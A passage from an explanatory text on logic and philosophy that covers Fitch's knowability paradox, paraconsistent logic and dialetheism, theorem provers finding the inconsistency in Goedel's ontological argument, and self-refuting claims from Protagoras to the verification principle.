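7. Not K(p and not Kp). (Line 4 has led to a contradiction.)
8. Necessarily, not K(p and not Kp). (Lines 4 to 7 used nothing but logic and the principles about knowledge.)
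9. It is not possible that K(p and not Kp). (From 8.)

Line 9 contradicts line 3. Anyone who keeps the knowability principle must therefore give up line 1:

10. There is no p such that p and not Kp.
11. For every p, if p then Kp.

So if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time. This is absurd, since there are many oaks whose leaves nobody will ever count.

The knowability principle is still consistent, because it would be true in a world with an omniscient being, as would line 11. The extra statement that some truths are never known refutes the principle. Berkeley believed in a God who perceives everything, so he could have accepted the conclusion. A philosopher who means that *human beings* could know every truth cannot rely on God's knowledge. She would have to hold that for every leaf count, some human being knows it at some time.

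This form of refutation is more powerful than the one Russell used on Frege, because it can refute theories that don't contradict themselves. It is also less secure, because it depends on a statement the critic adds, though here that statement is about as safe as any claim in philosophy.

### How defenders responded

Fitch's proof convinced many philosophers that the knowability principle was false. When W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn drew attention to the proof in 1976, philosophers took it as a refutation of verificationism. (*Theories that fail their own test* discusses verificationism as a doctrine about meaning.) Others were suspicious that a dozen lines could refute a serious theory of truth, and looked for a mistake. Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, doesn't think the result is paradoxical. He calls it an embarrassment to theories whose defenders had long overlooked a simple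 counterexample.

One way to resist the argument is to change the logic. In 1982 Williamson pointed out that defenders of knowability could adopt intuitionistic logic, which came out of the view that a mathematical truth depends on the constructions that prove it. Intuitionists don't allow the step from "it is not the case that not p" to p. Without this step, line 10 still follows but line 11 does not. Williamson showed that an intuitionist can then consistently hold both that there are no unknown truths and that not all truths are known.

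The intuitionist is still committed to the claim that if nobody ever knows that p, then not p. Strangely, it implies that if nobody ever finds out how many leaves the oak had, then it didn't have 41,207, or 41,208, or any other number, although it must have had some number. Some defenders accept consequences like this as part of what it means to tie truth to knowledge, and Dummett eventually welcomed them. This view has some appeal in mathematics but seems hard to accept for leaves.

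Another response is to narrow the principle. Neil Tennant limited it to truths that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes "p and nobody ever knows that p" and very little else. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that Tennant had given no reason for the restriction except avoiding Fitch's proof, which would make it ad hoc. Tennant replied that the restricted principle still conflicts with realism. A realist presumably thinks that some truths may be unknowable because of their subject matter, not just because of a few logical tricks, and the restricted principle denies this.

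Tennant's reply is fair as far as it goes. The restriction keeps the part of the principle that the two sides cared about, and gives up only a part that logic shows to be false. It may not be enough, though. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno derived the same conclusion without ever applying the principle to Fitch's troublesome sentence. They assumed that whoever knows something also knows that she knows it, and that if it is possible to know a statement, then the statement is true. Given an unknown truth p, their argument runs roughly like this:

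- By the restricted principle, it is possible that somebody knows p.
- So it is possible that somebody knows that somebody knows p.
- But what it is possible to know is true, so somebody knows p.

This contradicts the assumption that p is unknown. Defenders can deny one of the added assumptions, and the one about knowing that you know is open to doubt, because people often know things without realising it.

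Dummett once proposed a different restriction, applying the principle only to basic statements and defining the truth of complex statements in terms of them. Dorothy Edgington tried changing what people would have to know. In her version, someone in a merely possible situation where people do count the leaves could know that in *our* situation the oak had 41,207 leaves and nobody knew it. Williamson asked how this person could have thoughts about our situation in particular when nothing connects her with it. Edgington later answered that the person could if her situation shared enough of its causal history with ours.

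The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. But each of these defenders gave up either part of classical logic or the original form of the principle. This is what Popper said people do when they refuse to accept a contradiction, and the debate now includes several more careful versions of the principle.

### Logics without explosion

JC Beall proposed a more radical response to Fitch. He thinks there may be some p for which Kp and not Kp are both true, in which case the contradiction in line 6 is no reason to reject anything. As evidence he offered a puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is unknown." If somebody knows the sentence, then it is true, so nobody knows it. That contradiction proves that nobody knows it. But this is what the sentence says, so now we do know it.

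Beall can say this only if he rejects explosion, because otherwise a single true contradiction would make every statement true. A logic in which contradictions don't entail everything is called paraconsistent, and there are many. One reason to want them is that scientists sometimes use inconsistent theories without concluding that every statement is true. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, for example, electrons circle the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also relied on James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which entail that such electrons must radiate.

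Popper accepted that people can keep using an inconsistent theory, with makeshift methods for avoiding its false consequences, and that such a theory may lead to a better one. But he thought that anyone content with these methods would have no reason to look for the better theory. Bohr's theory fits Popper's description well, since physicists used it and then replaced it. We can explain how they managed to reason with it without thinking it was true.

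The philosopher Graham Priest goes much further and holds that some contradictions are true, a view known as dialetheism. His best example is the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, because that is what it means. If it is not true, then it is true, for the same reason. Priest concludes that it is both. He also accepts the contradiction in Russell's paradox, which Frege considered a disaster. For Priest, it is a fact about collections that the collection of all collections that aren't members of themselves both is and isn't a member of itself.

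Priest (1989), in *Dialectic and Dialetheic*, also answers Popper's proof directly. He agrees with Popper that Hegel and Marx meant their contradictions literally, against the many interpreters who think they meant conflicts or opposing tendencies, and he thinks they were right to. (Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic*, by contrast, argues that Popper's three-step picture of dialectic was too narrow.) On Priest's view the proof fails because some sentences are both true and false. Suppose that "The sun is shining" is one of them, and that "Caesar was a traitor" is simply false:

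- Line 1 is true, because "The sun is shining" is true.
- Line 2 is true, because "The sun is shining" is also false.
- Line 3 is true, because one of its alternatives is true.
- Line 4 is false.

So disjunctive syllogism has led from true premises to a false conclusion, which no valid rule can do. Popper had noticed that his defence of this rule tacitly relied on the law that p and not-p can't both be true, and he remarked that he would have to be more careful if that law were in dispute. Priest does dispute it, so the proof from sunshine to Caesar can't settle the dispute.

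### Was Popper right that such logics are too weak?

Popper also replied that he had investigated whether a logic without explosion was possible, and had found that it was. But the system was extremely weak. It lacked even modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from "if p then q" and p, and Popper thought it useless for drawing inferences.

His complaint applies equally to the simplest logic that Priest uses. Logicians often define "if p then q" as "not-p or q". Under that definition, modus ponens amounts to disjunctive syllogism and fails on the same example. If p is both true and false and q is only false, then "not-p or q" and p are both true, but q isn't.

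Popper's claim was true of the system he examined but not of every paraconsistent logic. In the United States, Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed relevant logics, in which "if p then q" can be a logical truth only if p and q have some content in common. "If the sun is shining and not shining, then Caesar was a traitor" is therefore not a logical truth. The conditional in these logics is not defined by means of "or", and it obeys modus ponens. They drop disjunctive syllogism instead. They also block Popper's other proof, because they don't allow his reversing rule for premises joined by "and". The Russian logician Ivan Orlov had already set out the axioms of one such logic in 1929, but hardly anyone noticed.

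Keeping modus ponens creates a new problem for anyone who wants to accept the liar paradox. The logician Haskell Curry found a paradox that involves no negation. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then everything is true."

1. Suppose that C is true. Then if C is true, everything is true, because that is what C means.
2. By modus ponens, everything is true.
3. So we have shown that if C is true, everything is true.
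4. But this is just C. So C is true.
5. By modus ponens again, everything is true.

Priest can't solve the paradox just by calling C both true and false, because if C is true at all, then everything is true. Dialetheists usually respond by weakening the logic again. The argument uses the supposition that C is true twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it, so they drop the rule that lets them count the two uses as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), even this may not be enough for stronger versions of the paradox. Popper's worry about weakness was too simple, but the need to weaken the logic again gives it some support.

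Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, suggests that we could live without modus ponens. In the logic he discusses, p and "if p then q" don't entail q, but they do entail that either q is true or p is both true and false. We almost always conclude q without noticing the alternative, because we reject contradictions on sight. Beall thinks that what we call applying modus ponens is this logical inference followed by a sensible refusal to believe a contradiction. The refusal isn't a law of logic, so in rare cases like the liar paradox we may accept the contradiction instead.

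The same reasoning justifies the everyday use of disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". We use it when we refute all but one of a set of rival theories and accept the one that remains. If a refuted theory could be both true and false, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

Dialetheism also threatens refutation more directly. If a critic proves that your theory is false, you could agree and add that it is also true. The philosopher Terence Parsons complained that when Priest replies "not A" to somebody who has asserted A, the other person can't tell whether Priest disagrees. Priest answers that rejecting a statement is a different act from accepting its negation, and that he can reject A outright. He also requires separate evidence for each contradiction he accepts, so an argument that the liar sentence is both true and false doesn't show that Brisbane both is and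 isn't in Australia. On this view, consistency is one of several virtues of a theory, alongside simplicity and explanatory power.

If Priest is right, showing that a theory entails a contradiction doesn't conclusively refute it. In practice this helps very few theories. To keep a contradiction, a defender needs a strong argument for each side of it, as there is with the liar paradox. Someone whose theory merely happens to entail a contradiction has no such arguments, and can't use the ones from the liar paradox. Dialetheism would not have helped the detective, because there was no good reason to believe that her suspect was in two cities at once.

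### What consistency does not show

Describing one situation in which a set of assumptions would all be true proves that they are consistent. For the knowability principle, a world with an omniscient being is such a situation. The situation need not be real, so the principle is consistent, but it is still false if some truths are never known.

Failing to find a contradiction shows even less. Frege's first volume had been in print for nine years before Russell wrote to him about the contradiction in it. No general procedure can determine, for every set of statements, whether it is inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of databases. Anyone can check a contradiction once somebody has derived it, but calling a theory consistent often means only that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

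A theorist can also make a theory consistent by claiming less. Frege could have escaped Russell's paradox by deleting Basic Law V without replacing it, but then he could not have derived arithmetic. The value of a repaired theory depends on whether it still solves the problem it was meant to solve. Replacing Basic Law V with Hume's Principle is a better repair than deleting it because arithmetic can still be derived.

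Computer programs can also find hidden contradictions. One found a contradiction in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and *Finding contradictions with theorem-proving software* explains how.

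## Finding contradictions with theorem-proving software

You can check Popper's proof about Caesar without knowing who Caesar was, because each line follows from earlier ones by a rule about the form of the sentences. A machine can apply such rules. Leibniz hoped that philosophers with an exact enough language could settle their disputes as accountants do, by calculating. Some philosophers and computer scientists now write metaphysical theories as lists of axioms and investigate them with reasoning software. They call this work computational metaphysics, and the Stanford Metaphysics Research Lab's *Computational Metaphysics* quotes Leibniz as a kind of motto.

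Theorem-proving software can find contradictions like the one Russell found by hand in Frege's system. Its best-known result so far is a contradiction in a proof of God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel.

### Three kinds of program

A theorem prover takes a list of axioms and a target statement and searches for a derivation of the target. Someone who suspects that a theory is inconsistent can make a contradiction the target. The commuter believes that the number 12 leaves at 8:05 every weekday and that it never runs on Tuesdays. Given these two beliefs, a prover would derive the contradiction almost at once.

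A model finder tries to build a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true. If the commuter believes instead that the bus never runs on Sundays, a model finder could produce a week's timetable that fits both beliefs, which would prove them consistent. It can also prove that a statement doesn't follow from the axioms, by finding a situation in which the axioms are true and the statement is false.

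A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. Most of the work below uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, must accept each step. Isabelle can also call outside provers and a model finder named Nitpick. The provers are large programs that may contain mistakes, so Isabelle tries to rebuild their proofs in a form that its kernel can check.

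### Gödel's axioms

Gödel worked on his ontological argument for decades, drawing on Anselm and Leibniz. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount how it became known in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*. In the spring of 1970, Gödel asked the logician Dana Scott to look after some papers in confidence, and one of them contained a brief sketch of the argument. Scott mentioned a slightly altered version in a seminar, and the news spread quickly. Researchers later found a fuller manuscript, dated 1970, among Gödel's papers.

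Gödel's one undefined notion is that of a positive property. Below, P(X) means that the property X is positive, and □ means "necessarily". A property X entails a property Y if, necessarily, whatever has X also has Y. For example, being square entails being rectangular. The axiom numbering is simpler than Gödel's.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Godlike | x has every positive property | G(x) ≡ ∀X(P(X) → X(x)) |
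| Essence | X entails every property that x has | X Ess x ≡ ∀Y(Y(x) → □∀y(X(y) → Y(y))) |
| Necessary existence | For each essence of x, it is necessary that something has it | NE(x) ≡ ∀X(X Ess x → □∃y X(y)) |
| Axiom 1 | If two properties are positive, so is having both | P(X) ∧ P(Y) → P(X ∧ Y) |
| Axiom 2 | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive | P(¬X) ↔ ¬P(X) |
| Axiom 3 | A positive property is necessarily positive | P(X) → □P(X) |
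| Axiom 4 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |
| Axiom 5 | Whatever a positive property entails is positive | P(X) ∧ □∀y(X(y) → Y(y)) → P(Y) |

The definition of essence is the hardest to grasp. Being the number seven is an essence of seven, because anything that is the number seven must also have every other property of seven, such as being odd, prime and greater than six.

Most provers work in a logic that has no symbol for necessity. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson got round this by treating a statement as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A prover can then handle "necessarily p" as "p is true in every possible world", or at least in every world that counts as possible from the one we start in.

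### The property that nothing could have

In 2013 the theorem prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from these axioms, which philosophers had not noticed despite discussing the argument since the early 1970s. Robert Adams came close when he pointed out that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

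Leo-II's proof was hard to read. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that it took them a long time to understand and verify it, which they did by reconstructing it in Isabelle. The proof is short in ordinary language. Let Z be the property of being different from itself, which nothing could have.

1. Z entails every property. For Z not to entail some property, there would have to be a possible thing that had Z and lacked that property, and nothing could have Z.
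2. So Z is an essence of everything, by the definition of essence.
3. Suppose something has necessary existence. Then each of its essences is a property that something necessarily has, so something has Z. This is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence.
4. By the same reasoning as in line 1, necessary existence entails every property, including Z.
5. Necessary existence is positive (axiom 4), so Z is positive (axiom 5).
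6. Z also entails not-Z, by line 1, so not-Z is positive (axiom 5).
7. But exactly one of Z and not-Z is positive (axiom 2).

Line 3 assumes that whatever is necessary is true, but Benzmüller and Scott note that the contradiction follows even in the weakest standard modal logic, which lacks this assumption. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss* contains a machine-checked derivation in six short steps.

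The proof of the contradiction doesn't use the definition of a godlike being, or axioms 1 and 3. The contradiction comes entirely from how Gödel combined essence with necessary existence. Because anything follows from a contradiction, his axioms prove both that God exists and that he doesn't.

The proof depends on thinking of Z, an odd property to consider when reflecting on God. According to Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, Leo-II found Z by what they call blind guessing. One of its rules lets it put candidate properties into a formula without any hint from the rest of the proof that they will help.

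### Two ways to repair the axioms

Scott's seminar version defined an essence of x as a property that x *has* and that entails every property of x. In symbols, he added one clause:

> X Ess x ≡ X(x) ∧ ∀Y(Y(x) → □∀y(X(y) → Y(y)))

Scott thought the addition was natural and did not know that it removed a contradiction. With the addition, Z is no longer an essence of anything, because nothing has Z, and the derivation stops at line 2.

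Blocking one derivation doesn't prove that there is no other. For that one needs a model, and Nitpick found a tiny one, with one possible world and one being in it. In such a small world there are only two properties to consider, one that the being has and one that it lacks. Let the first be positive and the second not:

- Axioms 1 and 2 hold, because the only positive property combined with itself is still positive, and its negation is the other property.
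- Axiom 3 holds because there is no other world in which the positive property could fail to be positive.
- Axiom 4 holds because the being's only essence is the property it has, and something has that property in the only world there is. So the being has necessary existence, which makes necessary existence the positive property.
- Axiom 5 holds because the positive property doesn't entail the other one.

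All the axioms are true here at once, so they are consistent.

Benzmüller and Scott tried a second repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes entailment so that X entails Y only if X is not the empty property, the one that nothing could have. This stops the derivation at line 1. Nitpick again confirmed consistency, but it produced two models. One was the model above. In the other, the only being is merely possible and doesn't exist in the only world, the empty property is positive, and nothing is godlike.

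A critic can use a model finder even when a theory is consistent, to find a situation that the axioms allow but their author would reject. In one model of Gödel's axioms, being different from oneself counts as a positive property, which he can hardly have wanted. The axioms no longer allow this model if axiom 1 covers any number of properties at once, including infinitely many, as Gödel asked in a footnote.

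The second repair also shows why the difference between provers and proof assistants matters. Four provers reported a proof that, on this version, a godlike being is possible. Isabelle couldn't rebuild any of their proofs in a form its kernel accepted, so Benzmüller and Scott marked the step as unverified.

(*Choosing which assumption to give up* discusses how to decide between repairs.)

### If it is true, it had to be

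With Scott's clause, the conclusion Gödel wanted follows from the axioms. Scott also took it as an axiom that being godlike is a positive property, though he could have derived this using Gödel's footnote. The argument runs as follows. A property that nothing could have isn't positive, because it would entail its own negation. Being godlike is positive, so there could be a godlike being. It would have necessary existence, because that is positive, and being godlike would be one of its essences. So if there were a godlike being, it would be necessary that there is one. In the standard modal logic S5, whatever could be necessary is necessary, so it is necessary that there is a godlike being.

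Isabelle has verified every step of this, but the same axioms also entail what logicians call modal collapse. Whatever is true is necessarily true. Jordan Howard Sobel had noticed this in the 1980s, and theorem provers confirmed it. Suppose that you had toast for breakfast today:

1. Every godlike being has the property of being such that you had toast today. (While you did have toast, everything has this property.)
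2. Being godlike is an essence of any godlike being, so it entails all of that being's properties, including this one.
3. Necessarily, there is a godlike being. So necessarily, you had toast today.

Even a determinist can allow that the world might have started differently. Modal collapse rules that out too.

*Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) calls modal collapse "a sort of constricted inconsistency". The phrase is suggestive but too strong. The model with one world and one being contains no contradiction, and whatever is true in it is necessarily true because there is no other world. As with Fitch's proof, the axioms contradict a statement that most people accept, in this case that some things could have been otherwise. A critic who accepts that statement has a reason to reject the axioms, but someone who thinks everything is necessary does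 not. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably held the latter view and welcomed the result.

Other philosophers have looked for versions that avoid the collapse. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of axiom 2, that the negation of a positive property isn't positive. This allows neutral properties, and Anderson adjusted the definitions of godlikeness and essence to match. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to the fixed collection of things that have a property instead of the property itself, which may belong to different things in different worlds. Kirchner and colleagues report that computers confirmed both versions as valid and free of modal collapse. But Anderson's version allows several godlike beings that differ only in neutral properties.

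A model can also show which axiom is responsible. In 2026 Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued that modal collapse occurs in any argument that gives the positive properties the structure Gödel's axioms give them and puts God at the centre of that structure. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, replied with a model of two worlds and a single being that exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones the being has there, so it is godlike in both. The positive properties have the required structure in each world, but there is no collapse, because if it rains only in the second world, it is true there that it is raining, but not necessarily true.

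Axiom 3 fails in this model because the property of being such that it is raining is positive in the second world but not in the first. Adding axiom 3 back restores the collapse. If such a property is positive in one world, it must then be positive in both, so it has to rain in both. Benzmüller proved that, given the required structure, axiom 3 and modal collapse are equivalent. A critic who objects to the collapse therefore knows which axiom to reject, at least if she accepts the rest.

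### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

Gödel's argument takes up a page, whereas Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects is a whole system of metaphysics, meant to explain what numbers and possible worlds are, among other things. Zalta distinguishes two ways of having a property. The ordinary way is to exemplify it, as you exemplify being human. Abstract objects can also encode properties, which roughly means that the properties are part of the object's description. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective but, as a fictional character, doesn't exemplify it. The theory's main principle is that for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting the condition.

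This principle is permissive, and it produces a paradox much like Russell's. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify. Holmes, for example, has K. By the main principle, there is an abstract object k that encodes only K.

1. Suppose that k exemplifies K. Then k encodes some property that it doesn't exemplify. It encodes only K, so it doesn't exemplify K after all.
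2. So k doesn't exemplify K. But k encodes K, so it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. That is what it takes to exemplify K, so k exemplifies K.

Zalta knew about this paradox and had blocked it with a grammatical rule that no complex name for a property could contain a claim about encoding, so K had no name in his language. But when Daniel Kirchner formalised the theory in Isabelle, he found that the rule didn't apply to claims about encoding inside a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so".

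The description "the thing that is identical to x and encodes a property it doesn't exemplify" picks out x if x has K, and otherwise picks out nothing. If we then say of that thing something that is true of everything, such as that it either is or isn't raining, the resulting statement is true exactly when x has K. This reintroduces K in a different form.

The repair was to stop assuming that every well-formed name for a property names one. K may now appear in the language, but it refers to nothing, like "the largest number". Kirchner (2024), in *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics*, reports an Isabelle version of the revised theory that is consistent as long as Isabelle's own logic is. He also used it to check a derivation of the basic laws of arithmetic that follows Frege's method. The process improved the axioms of Zalta's theory, which is how Popper thought criticism should work.

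### One premise instead of three

Theorem-proving software can be useful without finding a contradiction. Some of the earliest work used Prover9, which handles a simpler logic than Leo-II. Branden Fitelson and Zalta used it to find an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left to readers as an exercise. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta had reconstructed Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God with three premises, and Prover9 derived the conclusion from just one of them.

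This result doesn't refute Anselm, but critics who reject the reconstruction's conclusion must reject that one premise. Objections to either of the others don't block the conclusion.

Provers can also settle disputes about whether some claims follow from others. Petr Hájek claimed that two axioms in Anderson's version of Gödel's argument follow from the rest. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that they do only if the same individuals exist in every possible world, and Hájek accepted the correction. But Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, tested the claim with and without this assumption and found that the two axioms are redundant either way, as Hájek had first claimed.

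### The translation is a conjecture

Anderson also suggested a mixed reading, on which "there is" covers only existing things in some parts of the argument and all possible things in others. On that reading, Benzmüller and colleagues found a countermodel to the argument's conclusion. So the argument's validity can depend on how someone translates "there is" into symbols. Anyone formalizing the argument faces similar choices about whether positivity belongs to properties or to collections of things, and about which modal logic to assume.

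These choices are guesses about what the philosopher meant. Strictly, Leo-II showed only that the axioms of the 1970 manuscript are inconsistent as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo translated them. Their translation follows the text closely, so the manuscript as it stands is inconsistent. It is less clear that Gödel's idea was inconsistent. Annika Kanckos and Tim Lethen found that Gödel's earlier notes include the clause Scott added, and nobody knows whether Gödel left it out in 1970 on purpose. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller think Scott's changes preserve the essential content of the argument. If they are right, the software found a slip that can be corrected without abandoning Gödel's argument.

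The translation can also introduce a subtler error, because the provers' logic allows names for individual possible worlds and ordinary modal logic doesn't. A prover might therefore derive something from the translated axioms that doesn't follow from the originals. Benzmüller's *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) checks for this in the results he and Scott published, and finds that every one has a proof without such names. Kirchner dealt with the same problem in Zalta's theory by adding a layer that restricts the software to the theory's own axioms and rules.

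### What the programs can't settle

No general procedure can determine in every case whether a set of axioms is consistent, so every tool will sometimes fail. When Benzmüller and Scott used Nitpick to search for a model of Gödel's original axioms, the result was "unknown". Leo-II's proof shows that no model exists, but Nitpick's failure to find a small one doesn't establish this.

Sometimes neither a proof nor a finite model exists. When axiom 1 covered only pairs of properties, and not infinitely many at once, the provers couldn't derive the claim that a godlike being is possible, and Nitpick couldn't find a countermodel. Benzmüller showed that the claim doesn't follow, using a model whose individuals are the natural numbers. Its positive properties include being greater than 1, being greater than 2, and so on for every number. For any finite list of these properties, some number has them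 all. But no number is greater than every number, so nothing has all the positive properties, as a godlike being must. No countermodel has finitely many worlds and individuals, so a program that searches only finite situations could have run forever without finding one. A person had to think of this countermodel before Isabelle could check it.

The most serious limit of this method is that philosophers rarely write axioms. Frege, Gödel and Zalta did, which made it possible to derive contradictions from their work. To test Hume's argument for idealism, someone would first have to express "All our knowledge consists of sense-impressions" in symbols and decide what counts as knowledge. If a prover then found a contradiction, Hume's defenders could say the translation was wrong, and they might well be right.

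Language models may make the translating less work. Benzmüller and Scott note growing interest in autoformalisation, the automatic translation of proofs and arguments from ordinary language into symbols. Benzmüller also acknowledges that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, supported his work on *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, especially the Isabelle files. Isabelle's kernel accepted proofs of 125 of the 170 statements in these files, including those about the two-world model and the infinite one. The other 45 depend on Nitpick's searches. Isabelle runs through all 170 in about fifteen seconds.

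The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so it should reject an invalid step whether a language model or a logician wrote it. It can't catch a mistranslation, because a proof about the wrong formula can still be valid. Benzmüller reviewed the files himself and takes full responsibility for them. His paper describes a logician working with a language model on axioms he already knew well. This is some evidence that such models can help with formal criticism, but it doesn't show how well they find faults in philosophical arguments on their own.

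## Theories that fail their own test

The sentence "I'm not shouting" is logically consistent, and it is true of most people most of the time. But if someone shouts it, it is false, and anyone who hears it can tell.

A claim is self-refuting if applying it to itself shows that it is false or that nobody can properly assert it. Critics like this objection because it requires no experiment or rival theory and seems to rely on what the theory's defender has already said. But critics often prove less than they think, and the defender can keep the theory by changing its wording slightly.

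### What Mackie distinguished

The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the logic of self-refutation in a 1964 paper, which Brandon (1982) explains with everyday examples in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. The shouter's mistake is *pragmatic* self-refutation, in which the way someone presents a claim conflicts with the claim itself, so he can correct the mistake by whispering the claim instead.

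An *absolutely* self-refuting claim is false however anyone presents it. If "There are no truths" were true, there would be at least one truth. So it is false, and there are truths. "John knows that John knows nothing" is false for a similar reason. If he knew it, it would be true, and then he would know nothing, including that. John may still know nothing, but he can't know that he knows nothing. Similarly, Fitch's proof shows that nobody can know both that a particular claim is true and that nobody ever knows it.

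Mackie's remaining kind, *operational* self-refutation, depends on what people commit themselves to when they seriously assert something. If you assert that grass is green, you present yourself as believing it. So nobody can coherently assert "I believe nothing" in any way, although it is true of someone in a deep enough coma. Brandon's example is Descartes, who could never have coherently asserted that he was not thinking, although this is true now that he is dead.

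The legal philosopher John Finnis overlooked this when he used Mackie's work to argue that truth is worth pursuing. Finnis said that operationally self-refuting claims are inevitably false, and that anyone who asserts something treats its truth as worth caring about, so nobody can coherently deny that truth is a good. Brandon replies that Finnis's argument leaves unclear whether he means some truths or all of them, though Finnis makes clear elsewhere that he means all. If I insist that the number 12 bus leaves at 8:05, I show that I care about the truth of at least one claim, but I don't commit myself to caring how many leaves an oak has. Mackie's results show only that nobody can coherently assert that *no* truth matters, which hardly anyone has ever wanted to assert.

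Mackie's three kinds don't cover claims that undermine their own support. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If there is insufficient evidence for this principle, then by its own standard it is wrong to believe it. That wouldn't make the principle false, but Clifford would be in no position to recommend it.

### Protagoras and the missing words

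Protagoras (c. 490–420 BCE) was one of the most important Greek sophists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020). He is best known for saying that man is the measure of all things. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato explains this with a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another. Protagoras says that the wind is cold for the first person and not cold for the second, so neither is wrong. He extends this to every belief, so whatever anyone believes is true for that person.

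Plato gives almost half the dialogue to refuting this, as Calenda (2024), in *Theaetetus 151e–186e*, points out. In the most famous passage, Socrates argues that Protagoras has to agree with his opponents:

1. Every belief is true. (Protagoras's doctrine.)
2. Some people believe that this doctrine is false.
3. So it is true that the doctrine is false.
4. So the doctrine is false.

The argument is valid, but line 1 leaves out the words "for the believer". With those words restored, the argument shows only that the doctrine is false for people who disbelieve it, which Protagoras could accept without changing his view.

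Many scholars have therefore thought the argument fails. Gregory Vlastos attributed the omission to carelessness. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, finds this hard to believe, because Plato includes the words when he states the doctrine shortly before. Erginel also cites Chappell, who once thought Plato had blundered but later rejected that view. Plato had just spent several pages on arguments he evidently considered bad because they mishandled such words, so he was unlikely to make the same mistake.

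Gail Fine's solution is to read Plato's Protagoras as holding that all beliefs are true without qualification, rather than as a relativist. On that reading, the four lines refute him. The refutation needs line 2, so the doctrine is not absolutely self-refuting in the way "There are no truths" is, but Socrates can supply that premise by disagreeing with Protagoras.

In 1976, Myles Burnyeat tried to save the argument while still reading Protagoras as a relativist. On his reading, "true for Socrates" means roughly "true in the world Socrates lives in", and the doctrine says that each person's beliefs settle what is so in that person's world. Socrates doesn't believe the doctrine. So it is false in his world, which means that his beliefs do not settle what is so there. But the doctrine was supposed to hold for everybody, and it fails for Socrates.

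Protagoras's obvious reply is that Burnyeat has again dropped the words "for Socrates" at the last step. It is false *for Socrates* that Socrates' beliefs settle things, but it may still be true for Protagoras that they do. Burnyeat answered that Protagoras can't keep adding such words forever. If he says "It is true for me that the doctrine is false for Socrates", we can ask whether *that* is how things are, or only how they are for him. If he adds another "for me", we can ask again. To assert anything, he must at some point say how things are.

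Erginel concludes that relativism about truth is either self-refuting or breaks the conditions of rational discussion in some other way. This seems right about Protagoras as a teacher. If he tells Socrates that the doctrine is simply true, he gives up the view that truth is always truth for someone. If he says only that it is true for Protagoras, Socrates learns something about Protagoras but has no reason to change his own mind. In Mackie's terms this is closest to operational self-refutation, so it doesn't prove the doctrine false, and it doesn't apply to someone who believes the doctrine without trying to teach it.

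Present-day relativists usually make truth relative to a conceptual framework, a shared system of concepts, rather than to each person. On this view, believing something is not enough to make it true, so relativists can say without refuting themselves that relativism is true in every framework, even those whose users mostly reject it. But they would then have to argue that it holds in all of them, and would have admitted that at least one truth doesn't vary between frameworks.

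### The verification principle

Around 1930 the Vienna Circle thought it had a quick way to eliminate bad philosophy. According to its verification principle, a sentence has cognitive meaning, and so can be true or false, only if it is analytic or some possible observation would count for or against it. An analytic sentence, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", is true or false solely because of what its words mean.

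The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had studied in Vienna, popularised the principle in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Popper's criticisms of idealism were limited because a metaphysician's conclusion may be true even if the arguments for it are bad. Ayer knew this, so he attacked the conclusions themselves. Nobody could then see the far side of the moon, but he knew what he would have to see there to learn whether it had mountains. By contrast, he could imagine no observation that would bear on a remark he had taken at random from the idealist F. H. Bradley, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", and he called it nonsense. He said the same of the metaphysical dispute between realists and idealists. If he was right, Popper did not need reasons to reject idealism, because it made no meaningful claim to reject.

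The verification principle itself looks neither analytic nor verifiable. Hume's readers could understand the suggestion that the world consists of their own impressions, and calling that suggestion meaningful doesn't misuse the word, as calling a husband a bachelor misuses "bachelor". Observers could record how people use the word "meaningful", but the records would probably count against the Circle. So if the principle is true, it has no cognitive meaning, and since a sentence without cognitive meaning isn't true, the principle can't be true as a statement.

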